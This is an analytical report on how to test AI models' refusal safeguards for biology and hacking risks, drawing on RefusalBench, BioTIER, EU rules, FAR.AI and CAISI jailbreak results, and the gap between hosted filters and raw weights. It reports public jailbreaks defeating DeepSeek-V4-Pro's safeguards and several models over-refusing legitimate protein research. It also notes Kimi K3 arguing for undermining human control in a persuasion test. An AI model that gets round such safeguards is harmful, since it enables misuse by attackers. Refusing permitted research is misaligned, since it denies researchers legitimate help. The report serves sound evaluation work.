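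Even an accurate comparison of capabilities can understate the added risk. According to Williams and colleagues, a second dangerous model adds no misuse risk only if attackers know about the first one, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. BioTIER gives some support to the last condition, since a second permissive model answered hardly any prompts that DeepSeek-V3.1 had refused. However, two models might still have complementary skills.

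The second condition is doubtful for Beam and Kimi K3. K3 has more than five times as many parameters as Beam, so some people who could not run K3 could run Beam. Reflection AI also advertises that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. This helps ordinary users, but it also means that models with equal test scores can differ in how many people are able to run them.

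The case for counting only added risk is weaker for accidents than for misuse. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* imagines a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. A second laboratory with the same security would not make the first one's risk negligible. One such laboratory would have about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two would have about a 21% chance. The analogy works well for an AI system that might cause harm by itself, but less well for a terrorist, who may gain little from a second model that gives the same advice.

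### What the EU requires of a reference model

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act's rules for the most advanced models, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. It lets a company skip some steps, including independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", but it restricts which models can serve as that reference. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company releasing three related models at once. Once the company has shown that the largest is safe, it can avoid repeating the full assessment for a smaller one with similar safeguards.

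A reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The company making the comparison has sufficient visibility into its architecture, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

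A recent undocumented model would normally fail the first condition. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all came out in 2026, so each would need a full assessment and a report. One of their developers could have sent the AI Office an unpublished report, but a competitor could not assume so.

An older model such as DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025, could meet the first condition by its date alone. The second condition, enough visibility into the model, would be harder to meet. The Code presumes enough visibility if a company has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. Anyone can download R1-0528's parameters, but they do not contain DeepSeek's threat model or a record of its safeguards. A company might argue that its own tests provide enough visibility, but it could not rely on the presumption.

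Even if R1-0528 qualified as the reference, it would be of little use to a leading developer, because a strong model released in late 2026 would easily outscore it. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on tests of both general and dangerous abilities. The Code disregards minor increases only if they do not materially raise the risk. The company must also leave a wide margin for whatever it does not know about the reference. If the reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

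These rules largely prevent companies from using an unexamined model to excuse a stronger successor, but they cover only this exemption. Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether the EU allows companies to use competitors as a baseline for other safety decisions. The Code does appear to allow such comparisons, but only with open models, when a company decides how closely to guard its weights against theft. The case for counting only added risk is most persuasive here, because thieves gain little by stealing a model if they can download a comparable one.

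### The reply to the rising-baseline objection

Defenders of the marginal-risk view reply that withholding a new model does not remove the old ones. If Reflection AI had kept Beam private, Kimi K3 would still have been on thousands of computers. Keeping Beam private could have prevented only the risk that Beam added, so on this view the company should answer only for that.

The argument that only added risk counts is good when applied to one company's release but weak when applied to an industry. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

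Defenders have a better reply to the complaint that an undocumented baseline is unexamined, which is that evaluators can examine the baseline themselves if it is an open-weight model. Reflection AI ran its biology tests on all 12 comparison models without needing to know what their developers intended. Kimi K3 is much easier to measure than a closed model whose safeguards change without notice.

Comparisons can be combined with a fixed limit. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can add up across releases that each look acceptable. Their framework sets "red lines", outcomes that are unacceptable whatever competitors have done, and requires suspending the release of any model that crosses one. They also ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative growth in capability should change the threshold for release.

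That answers much of the objection, but the amount of testing Tse and colleagues recommend still depends on the distance to the closed frontier, which keeps advancing. A model that would have needed the most intensive checks in 2025 could qualify for a simplified evaluation a year later without being any less dangerous. That would be reasonable only if defences, such as DNA order screening, had improved enough to offset the danger. Tse and colleagues do include society's resilience in their thresholds, but it is judged rather than measured.

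Developers could make the growth easier to see by reporting a fixed baseline beside the moving one. In Reflection AI's trial, that would have meant recruiting ten more novices and giving them a search engine instead of a model.

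## Telling a missing safeguard from a failed one

Comparing a model with others can show how much risk its release adds, but not what its developer should fix, which depends on whether a safeguard is missing or has failed. A model should behave differently in the two cases, so an outsider can often tell them apart by trying several kinds of request.

### Four measurements

The test needs four refusal rates for each hazard:

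1. Overt requests, which state a harmful aim or seek something with no innocent use.
2. Matched harmless requests, which resemble hazardous ones in subject, length and vocabulary but whose answers would hurt nobody.
3. Overt requests under a public jailbreak, meaning the first set again with a jailbreak that anyone could find.
4. Hazardous tasks with no stated bad purpose, such as writing an exploit for a known software flaw as if it were an ordinary programming job.

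The harmless requests have to be close to the hazardous ones. A model that refuses to discuss viruses at all would still answer a question about cookery, so that question wouldn't test its judgement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an earlier benchmark that used the same idea. The benchmark pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes, so that both excessive caution and excessive willingness lower a model's score.

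A public jailbreak is a modest attack. Experts with weeks to spare can get past most safeguards, so their success is weak evidence about whether the developer tried to build any. Developers can find public jailbreaks and train against them, and other testers can repeat a test that uses one.

The fourth rate is the hardest to judge, because security staff write exploits to test their own systems and vaccine researchers handle dangerous pathogens. A low rate shows where a safeguard's coverage ends, but does not establish that the safeguard should have covered more.

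Each explanation predicts a different combination of refusal rates:

| Explanation | Overt requests | Harmless requests | Overt requests with a jailbreak | Tasks with no stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Not robust | High | Low | Near zero | Varies |
| Poor coverage | High | Low | High | Low |
| Indiscriminate | High | High | Varies | High |

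The middle two rows are failed safeguards. A developer whose safeguard is not robust needs to train against attacks, and one whose safeguard has poor coverage needs to train on a wider range of hazardous examples. An indiscriminate safeguard stops hazardous requests but also blocks legitimate users, so the developer needs to add harmless examples to the training. A model can have more than one of these faults, and its faults in biology can differ from those in hacking, so testers should fill in the table separately for each hazard.

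Some of these rates are public. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the figure for biological safeguards is 6.2%.

The index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in December comes closer to the full test. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines harmful requests, harmless requests about the same type of harm, and adversarial versions, and that the company runs open-weight models locally without filters. But the index merges these results into one score, weighted towards refusals. A model that refuses everything until someone uses a jailbreak could score about the same as one that refuses a moderate share of requests throughout, although their developers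 would need to fix different problems. The index also covers the fourth measurement poorly because it leaves malicious use of tools to a later version.

### RefusalBench

The most useful published data for this test in biology come from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested 19 models from the United States, Europe and Asia in May 2026 to see which would refuse to help with legitimate research on protein design.

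The main set has 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. The prompts in each triple set the same kind of task and differ mainly in the protein involved. In one triple, the model has to design a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. Weidener and colleagues call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use. They assigned the levels by fixed rules based on official pathogen lists and a protein database, and checked that prompt length did not differ significantly between levels.

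A separate set has 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. They involve the same dangerous organisms and toxins, but each asks for practical steps towards making something more harmful and gives no defensive or medical reason. The team has withheld the wording of these prompts.

The two sets supply three of the four measurements. The 15 should-refuse prompts are overt requests, and the benign prompts are matched harmless ones. The dual-use prompts approximate hazardous tasks with no stated bad purpose, because they involve dangerous material in an ordinary research setting. RefusalBench includes no jailbreaks.

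Each model received each prompt five times through a public service, with a short instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant. Three other AI models served as judges and classified the responses to the main set by majority vote. In the rates below, a refusal is a response that declines the task or deflects to a different or narrower one. For the 15 should-refuse prompts, a simpler program looked for refusal phrases near the start of each response. On 150 prompts from the main set, it agreed with the three judges 97.3% of the time, and its only errors were missed refusals.

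To summarise how well a model tells hazardous prompts from harmless ones, the team used Youden's J, a statistic often used to assess medical tests:

J = hazardous refusal rate − harmless refusal rate

J is 1 for a model that refuses every hazardous prompt and no harmless one, 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, and negative for a model that refuses harmless prompts more often. With the dual-use prompts as the hazardous set, J is 0.013 − 0.000 = 0.013 for DeepSeek V3.2, 0.089 − 0.004 = 0.085 for GLM-5, and 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038 for Kimi K2.6.

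| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Should-refuse prompts refused | J with dual-use | J with should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% | 0.085 | 0.729 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |

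DeepSeek V3.2 fits the pattern of a missing safeguard. It refused one of 75 attempts at the should-refuse prompts. Those prompts are about as blatant as a request can be, so they were the most likely to trigger a narrow safeguard. The result also agrees with BioTIER, where the closely related V3.1 came last. This finding applies only to biology, since V3.2 may refuse other kinds of request.

Kimi K2.6 has nearly the same J for the opposite reason. It refused almost everything, including about nine in ten requests to work on ordinary human proteins, although a filter in the service the team used may account for some of these refusals. Its dual-use and benign refusal rates differ by about nine refusals in 235 attempts. J therefore cannot distinguish a missing safeguard from an indiscriminate one, so an evaluator who reports J should also report both refusal rates.

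Z.ai's GLM-5 is the most instructive of the three Chinese models because its result depends on which prompts count as hazardous. Weidener and colleagues class a J below 0.2 as poor and above 0.6 as high. GLM-5's J is poor when the dual-use prompts count as hazardous and high when the should-refuse prompts do. The model evidently had some protection against openly harmful requests, though it failed to refuse 20 of the 75 attempts. But it rarely refused work on a dangerous protein when the prompt gave a research setting, which is the pattern for poor coverage.

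Whether GLM-5 should have refused more dual-use prompts is debatable. A molecule that binds to a toxin might lead to a treatment for poisoning, so a developer could reasonably want its model to help design such a molecule. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version of J because the distinction is harder and, in their view, more relevant to biosecurity. But their rules classify a prompt by its organism or toxin, not by what someone could do with the answer. The should-refuse version is better for judging whether a safeguard exists, and the dual-use version is better for judging how far it extends.

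Anthropic's models show how a developer can increase refusals without making a model better at recognising danger. Claude Opus 4.5 refused every attempt at the dual-use prompts and 32.9% of attempts at the benign ones. Opus 4.7 also refused every dual-use attempt, but it refused 76.6% of the benign attempts, so J fell from 0.671 to 0.234. On BioTIER's harmless prompts, which cover biology more broadly, Opus 4.7 refused only about one in five. A model can therefore look indiscriminate in one specialty and fairly discriminating across the rest of biology.

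The team also varied the opening instructions for five models, using 36 of the prompts. The refusal rates of the three models from other companies, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 percentage points. Most of the change came from an instruction to decline anything that could plausibly help someone produce harmful biological agents. A model that almost never refuses can evidently follow a refusal policy when given one, so a company hosting it can easily, if only partly, make up for the missing refusals by adding such a policy to the opening instructions.

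### Country of origin

RefusalBench found no effect of jurisdiction on refusals, which would be important if the evidence were stronger. It compared ten American models with six Asian ones and got a p-value of 0.393. If country made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 39% of the time.

With so few models, the test could have missed a substantial difference. The 95% interval for the effect size is very wide. It runs from one region's models refusing more often in about 78% of all possible American-Asian pairings to the other region's models refusing more often in 70% of them. Europe had only one model, from Mistral, so the team could only describe its result.

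One model can also greatly change a group's average. The six Asian models refused an average of 16.8% of the benign prompts, but without Kimi K2.6 the average would be 1.9%. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that the test was underpowered and describe the result as a failure to detect an effect, not as proof that there is none.

The comparison also used only the benign prompts, so it tested whether models from one region are more likely to refuse harmless research, not whether they are more likely to lack a biological safeguard. The should-refuse prompts are more relevant to the second question, and the three lowest scorers on them came from three regions. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each refused one of 75 attempts. Kimi K2.6 refused all 75, as did GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and all four Claude models. These results are too few to settle the question, but they give an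 evaluator no good reason to assume a safeguard is missing because the developer is Chinese.

### Partial answers and repeated attempts

All four measurements depend on how testers count refusals, and many responses are neither refusals nor full answers. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the dual-use prompts, but 36.2% of its responses either left out something substantial or hedged, compared with 64.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a response might contain a full procedure followed by a warning, or only a few sentences of background. Weidener and colleagues did not grade how much help the partial answers gave, so we can't tell from the figures whether these models withheld anything important.

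*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats a refusal as an intermediate signal. Its evaluators first check whether the response contains a real refusal, then score separately how far it legitimises the harmful aim and how far it enables someone to achieve that aim. This matters most when measuring jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may get a model to start answering without producing anything useful, and a simple count would record that as a collapsed safeguard.

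Refusals can also be inconsistent. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models as agents, giving them tools in a computing environment without internet access. According to 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, covering hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy. Models carried out the request in about 15% of individual runs, but the average rose to 28.8% when Arena gave them five tries at each request. Testers should therefore state how many attempts per request they allowed when they report a rate.

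In Arena's test, models that began by using a tool carried out 26.9% of the requests, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. Refusal training for conversation may not transfer well to tool use, or models may reply in words mainly when a request is obviously dangerous. In either case, a tester who measures only conversation could overestimate the protection in a model that people will use as an agent.

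Kimi K3.1 Pro carried out 8.4% of the requests, the second-lowest rate of the 15, while MiniMax's M3.1 Flash carried out 44.2%. Kimi's low rate suggests that Moonshot's precautions for that model go beyond removing hacking material from its training data. But Arena's three subjects do not include biology, so its ranking doesn't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has a safeguard for biology.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

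An evaluator who used only direct requests would have given DeepSeek-V4-Pro a perfect score. *Security Stress Test* reports that when FAR.AI tested the model in May 2026, it blocked every direct request concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

FAR.AI then used three jailbreaks, and between 98% and 100% of the attacks succeeded in each field. One jailbreak had been public since the time of the previous model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro 100% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ordinary ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks did not simply produce worthless answers.

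A model with no safeguard would not have blocked every direct request, so the results point to a failed safeguard rather than a missing one. FAR.AI reached the model through DeepSeek's own service, and a filter there might have contributed to the refusals. If so, the jailbreaks got past that filter too.

The jailbreak was public before DeepSeek released V4-Pro, so DeepSeek could have found it and trained the model to resist it. FAR.AI concluded that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards had not fixed this known weakness. DeepSeek may not have looked for public jailbreaks, or it may have found this one and failed to fix it, and the results cannot show which.

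V4-Pro also appears to have poor coverage. It refused under 30% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, which is compatible with FAR.AI's result if FAR.AI's requests were blunter. In UK AISI's hacking tests, which didn't present the tasks as malicious, it refused only occasionally, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code).

FAR.AI published no refusal rate for matched harmless requests, so its results alone don't rule out that V4-Pro refuses indiscriminately. BioTIER makes that unlikely, because a model that refused anything resembling dangerous biology would have refused far more than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts. V4-Pro therefore seems to have a real safeguard, but it recognises only fairly obvious dangerous requests, and a known jailbreak defeats it even on those.

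Jailbreak resistance can also be weak in closed models from developers other than DeepSeek. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading American models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused 96% of attempts at RefusalBench's should-refuse prompts, so it too had looked well protected before it was attacked.

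### GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 provides three of the four measurements for hacking. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI added no filters, so the refusals came from the model.

For the jailbreak measurement, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with that jailbreak. CAISI also counted the relevant details in each response and found that the jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's responses. This safeguard resisted jailbreaks much better than V4-Pro's had in FAR.AI's test, although the two groups used different requests and different jailbreaks.

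By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks, which state no malicious purpose. With only ten tasks, a model that refused a quarter of such requests would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none. But GLM-5.2 also refused nothing in SaferAI's tests, which makes a high refusal rate implausible.

GLM-5.2 therefore has a hacking safeguard with poor coverage. It responds much more to a stated malicious purpose than to the work requested. CAISI did not report results for a matched set of harmless requests, but a model that refused hacking requests indiscriminately would have refused at least some of the exploit tasks.

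This may also explain a report that seems to contradict CAISI. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people had gotten past GLM-5.2's protections with very basic jailbreaks. CAISI's requests stated their malicious purpose clearly, whereas a request that conceals its purpose is more like the exploit tasks, which the model did not refuse.

The evidence on biology is less complete. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. It again appeared moderately robust to public jailbreaks. These results suggest that GLM-5.2 has a biological safeguard, but one that covers less than the American models' safeguards do. CAISI graded the answers for detail but not accuracy, so the results do not show how useful the answers would have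 been.

GLM-5 had shown a similar pattern on RefusalBench, refusing most of the openly harmful prompts but few of the dual-use ones. Two groups found the same weakness in two versions of the model, in biology and in hacking. That makes it more likely that the weakness comes from how Z.ai trains refusals than from an accident in one release.

Kimi K3 might have no hacking safeguard, or it might have one like GLM-5.2's that applies only when someone declares a malicious purpose. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not prevent exploit development, but their published assessment doesn't include a refusal rate for overt requests, so the test cannot yet distinguish the two possibilities. Thirty overt requests like those CAISI had already written would probably be enough to tell.

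### What behaviour cannot establish

Even with all four measurements, an evaluator cannot tell whether the developer intended the model to refuse. Developers often train a model on the outputs of another company's model, a technique called distillation. If those outputs include refusals, the new model may learn to refuse similar requests without its developer ever considering the hazard. Such a safeguard might look narrow or brittle, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the developer had tried to protect against biological misuse and done it badly.

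Comparing which prompts two models refuse is only a weak check on this. Weidener and colleagues grouped models this way, and Kimi K2.6 fell into the same group as the four Claude models, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Distillation could produce that resemblance, but so could several companies independently training their models to be more cautious about more dangerous organisms.

A near-zero refusal rate is just as ambiguous. The developer may have overlooked refusal training, deliberately left it out, or trained the model to refuse and then lost that behaviour in later training, and the released model could behave the same way in each case. Political censorship in the model doesn't resolve this, because it might show that the developer was able to restrict the model's answers, but not what it decided about weapons.

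Poor coverage may also be intentional. Z.ai might have wanted GLM-5.2 to write exploits for people who do not state a harmful purpose, because defenders need that help. According to The Next Web, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The same article reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark. A defender would have met the same refusals. If Z.ai chose to allow these requests for that reason, its safeguard works as designed, but outsiders cannot tell because Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

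DeepSeek supplied some of the missing information for its future models in a 12-page risk policy published on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will rate each model in four areas, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological hazards. If a model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek can release its weights under standard procedures. A more capable model will need risk mitigation and approval from an ethics committee, among other conditions.

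Under this policy, a future DeepSeek model might refuse almost no biology questions because the company had judged the model's biological abilities unremarkable. Its four refusal rates would look the same as those of a model whose developer had never considered biology. The model card should show the difference, because DeepSeek has promised to list there the risks it evaluated and its reasons for releasing the model. The policy covers only future releases, so it does not explain why V3.2 refused so little or why V4-Pro's refusals were so easy to overcome.

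## Whether a test measured the model or the service around it

Refusal rates can reveal a model's safeguards only if the model itself refused. If a filter in the service blocked the request or withheld the answer, the tester may see only an error message or a blank reply, and may mistake it for the model's refusal.

Results from BioSecBench-Refusal, a set of 107 biology tasks for AI agents, suggest that tests often measure the service around a model rather than the model itself. Sixty-one of the tasks are legitimate analyses, and 46 conceal a hazard. Wintermute (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software and found that the most common cause of refusals was a filter in the provider's service, which acted before the agent began to reason. Many combinations refused the legitimate tasks about as often as the hazardous ones, or more often.

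The Claude results in RefusalBench, the protein-design test, probably have the same cause. When Weidener and colleagues varied the opening instructions, the refusal rates of two Claude models changed by less than seven percentage points, far less than those of the other companies' models. Firm training could also keep refusal rates this steady, but Anthropic's service had flagged the great majority of these refusals as filtered content. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat their Claude figures as describing Anthropic's service, not the model's weights.

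### What each access path can show

The closest an outsider can get to observing a developer's intended safeguards is to test the developer's own service, which shows what protection the company gives its users. But a company may run several services. Kimi's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for developers who use Moonshot's models, says that the company's programming interface and its Kimi Assistant may differ in model version, standing instructions, tools and policies. It also says that Moonshot cannot disclose which safety rule blocked a request, so a tester can learn that a filter exists but not what it covers.

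A third-party host makes its own choices about safeguards, without the developer. Microsoft describes a filter on its Azure AI service that covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with optional detectors for jailbreaks. A tester who reached a model through Azure might credit the developer with Microsoft's filter. A tester who used a host with no filter might make the opposite mistake and judge the developer careless, even if it protects users of its own service.

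A tester who runs the weights on their own hardware can measure what the model learned in training, but would miss a filter like the one on DeepSeek's service.

Testers learn most by testing both the developer's service and the downloaded weights. If they send the same prompts to both, in the same week and with the same settings, the difference in refusal rates is a fair estimate of what the service adds.

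### The Kimi K2.6 discrepancy

Two biology tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, about a month apart, gave almost opposite results. In RefusalBench, in May 2026, the model refused 94.6% of all prompts. In BioTIER, on 8 June, it refused fewer than 30% of the high-risk prompts. It answered 324 of the 398, a count calculated from Marshall and colleagues' figures for one theme. K2.6 answered all 12 prompts in that theme, which were 3.70% of the high-risk prompts it answered.

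The results for harmless prompts conflict even more. K2.6 refused 91.5% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but at most about 2% of BioTIER's harmless ones, so the difference can't come from one test having more dangerous prompts than the other.

The prompts did differ in subject. RefusalBench's prompts cover only protein design and usually ask for a working method, whereas BioTIER's harmless prompts cover 24 areas of biology, with six on each. Both teams tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May, and both must have used a hosted service because the model has no public weights. It refused 57.9% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but about 2% or less of BioTIER's harmless ones, so protein-design requests evidently trigger refusals that general biology questions do not.

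The prompts alone are a less plausible explanation for K2.6's results. If they were the full explanation, the model would have to refuse to design a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, yet answer four-fifths of the questions that BioTIER's specialists consider high-risk. Protein engineering is one of BioTIER's 24 harmless areas, and K2.6 cannot have refused all six prompts in it, because that alone would have cut its score to 95.8%, and it scored higher than that. Those six prompts are an imperfect check, though, because they are more conceptual than RefusalBench's.

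A filter in the service could also explain K2.6's refusals. Weidener and colleagues reached their models through Anthropic's service, Amazon's Bedrock and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts. They do not name the host that ran K2.6, and they counted any reply that a service flagged as filtered as a direct refusal. Moonshot does have a filter, since Kimi's *Error codes* lists an error for requests whose input or output triggered a content safety review. A filter that reacted to biological vocabulary would block harmless and hazardous prompts at similar rates, which matches the pattern of K2.6's refusals.

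CAISI's tests also point towards a filter. CAISI ran K2.6 from downloaded weights with no filter added, and the model was apparently more willing to answer sensitive biological questions than GLM-5.2, which refused only a third of BioTIER's high-risk prompts. That agrees with K2.6's low refusal rate on BioTIER and suggests that something outside the weights produced its high rate on RefusalBench.

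Neither paper confirms this. Weidener and colleagues describe K2.6's behaviour as blanket refusal, but they do not attribute it to a filter or report how many refusals were filtered replies. Marshall and colleagues do not say how they accessed K2.6. If they also used Moonshot's service, a filter that blocked nearly everything in May should have blocked a lot in June, unless Moonshot had changed the filter or it reacted mainly to protein design.

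The two teams also scored blank replies differently. RefusalBench has a separate category for replies that are blank or cut short for reasons other than safety. BioTIER's graders judged an unflagged blank reply by the model's reasoning when they could recover it. A service that withheld K2.6's answers but left its reasoning visible could therefore have looked strict in one test and permissive in the other.

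This is probably not the main explanation, because only 0.9% of K2.6's replies to RefusalBench's dual-use prompts fell into the separate category. A related possibility is that the test program discarded blocked requests, which Moonshot's documentation lists as errors rather than completed replies. The program would then have counted only the requests that got through, making a heavily filtered service look permissive. Marshall and colleagues do not report how their program handled such errors.

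The most likely main cause is a filter, perhaps one especially sensitive to protein design, but this is still a guess. Running RefusalBench's 47 benign prompts directly on K2.6's weights could settle much of the question, and both are public. If the model answered nearly all of the prompts, then RefusalBench measured the service, whereas a refusal rate of about 90% would show that the model itself refuses protein design requests. Until someone runs that test, the 95% refusal rate is poor evidence that Moonshot trained K2.6 to refuse biology questions, and BioTIER's result is equally poor evidence that Moonshot's own service would answer them.

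### An audit of Kimi K3 on two hosts

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared the newer Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, reached through OpenRouter, with the official weights running without a filter on servers operated by the hosting company Together. Agarwal did the audit alone for Anzen Research, and Moonshot had not replied when it was published on 10 August.

| | Moonshot's service | Weights hosted by Together |
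|---|---|---|
| Filter | On | None |
| Reasoning before answering | On | Off |
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |

These rates appear to come from XSTest, whose prompts are general rather than biological. When run directly from its weights, K3 distinguished harmless requests from unsafe ones well, but Moonshot's service returned blank responses to most of the harmless prompts. Agarwal attributes the blank responses to the filter.

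The effect was even larger in biology, where Moonshot's service returned blanks for 93.1% of the 1,273 multiple-choice questions in WMDP-bio, the test Agarwal used. The test's designers wrote the questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a filter that blocks them isn't necessarily malfunctioning, even though Agarwal calls them benign and none is a request for help with a weapon. The blank replies to XSTest's harmless prompts are clearer evidence that the filter blocks too much.

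Blank replies can also make a capability score misleadingly low. Agarwal reports that K3 answered 88.9% of the biology questions correctly. A tester who used Moonshot's service and marked blanks as wrong would have measured at most 6.9%, which is worse than guessing. In the same audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% overall, but Anthropic's service had blocked 757 of the questions, and the model answered 65.1% of the rest correctly.

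The two arms of the audit differed in reasoning as well as filtering, so the gap between them does not measure the filter alone. A model that reasons first may recognise more requests as harmful, or may wrongly conclude that it should refuse harmless ones. Reasoning can also produce blank replies by using up the permitted length. In *API responsed with no "content" key*, a post on a Google developer forum, Ganwumeng reported getting no content from Gemini 3 Pro for nearly 60% of identical requests, and was advised to raise the length limit. The filter is still the more likely cause of K3's blanks, since multiple-choice questions seldom need much reasoning, but Agarwal does not list the reason the service gave for each blank.

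Other results in the audit are harder to interpret. On an honesty test, K3 scored 0.94 on Moonshot's service and 0.508 on Together's. In a persuasion test, it tried to argue for undermining human control in 7% of cases on Moonshot's service and 95% on Together's. Reasoning might have made K3 more honest and more cautious on Moonshot's service, or the filter there might have blanked many replies, since a blank reply contains no lies or arguments.

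A third test, with the weights on Together's servers and reasoning on, would separate the two causes. Testing Moonshot's service with reasoning off isn't possible, because K3 always reasons there, according to Kimi's help page. The 4.0% and 86.5% are therefore results for K3 in a mode that Moonshot doesn't offer its customers, although someone who runs the weights can choose it.

The audit is good evidence that Moonshot's service blocks far more than the weights refuse, but weak evidence of exactly how much more. An appendix gives 44.2% for unsafe prompts and 98.0% for safe ones in K3's XSTest run, without explaining how these relate to the main figures. Agarwal published many of his logs, but not K3's answers to the individual biology questions, so nobody else can check the blanks.

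Agarwal also encountered a safeguard that refusal rates don't measure. He sent biology questions to OpenAI's service, both to test GPT-4o and to have another OpenAI model grade answers. OpenAI let almost all of this traffic through, then revoked his access within about two days for prohibited biological use. The replies alone would have suggested that the service had almost no protection. A tester who wants to know what a developer intended should therefore record warnings and account closures as well as refusals.

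### BioTIER's repeat run in July 2026

A service can also change while its name stays the same. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated BioTIER on four leading closed models, using the same prompts and grading. They had first tested three of them on 11 or 12 May and the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, on 28 May.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
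| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In about seven weeks, Gemini went from the lowest refusal rate of the four models to the second highest. Claude's score stayed steady, which makes it unlikely that the grading had drifted, although Claude had two fewer weeks to change. All four models' results on harmless prompts changed by at most about two points.

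In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from Google's service, but in July almost all did. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the rise in refusals to these service-level refusals. The May figure therefore measures what the model refused, while the July figure mostly measures a filter. The July run doesn't show whether the model would still have refused 45.5% without the filter, because the filter stopped those requests first.

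The cause of the other two changes is less clear. SecureBio takes the shifting scores as evidence that companies are modifying their system-level safeguards. But OpenAI or xAI could also have updated the model itself under the same name, and an outsider could not easily tell which had happened.

A refusal rate for a hosted model therefore needs a test date, and it is weak evidence of the rate on any other date. Marshall and colleagues ran their original tests between 6 April and 24 June, so a ten-point gap between two services tested weeks apart might reflect changes over time as much as differences between the companies. The problem is worse for an undocumented service, because a filter found months after launch, like DeepSeek's undated one, is weak evidence of what the developer intended at release.

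The AI models used to grade a test can also become unavailable. By 29 May, Weidener and colleagues had lost access to two of the three models that graded RefusalBench's main test, and had to replace them before grading newer models. Testers who keep the original responses can at least have new graders mark them.

Downloaded weights stay the same, so a later test with the same settings should give the same result apart from chance.

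### What CAISI's choice of path leaves out

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only from downloaded weights on its own servers, and it warned that tests of Z.ai's service or third-party hosts might give different results, especially for safeguards. To make its copy resemble what customers receive, it ran the compressed version of the weights that Z.ai appeared to use, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check for errors in the setup.

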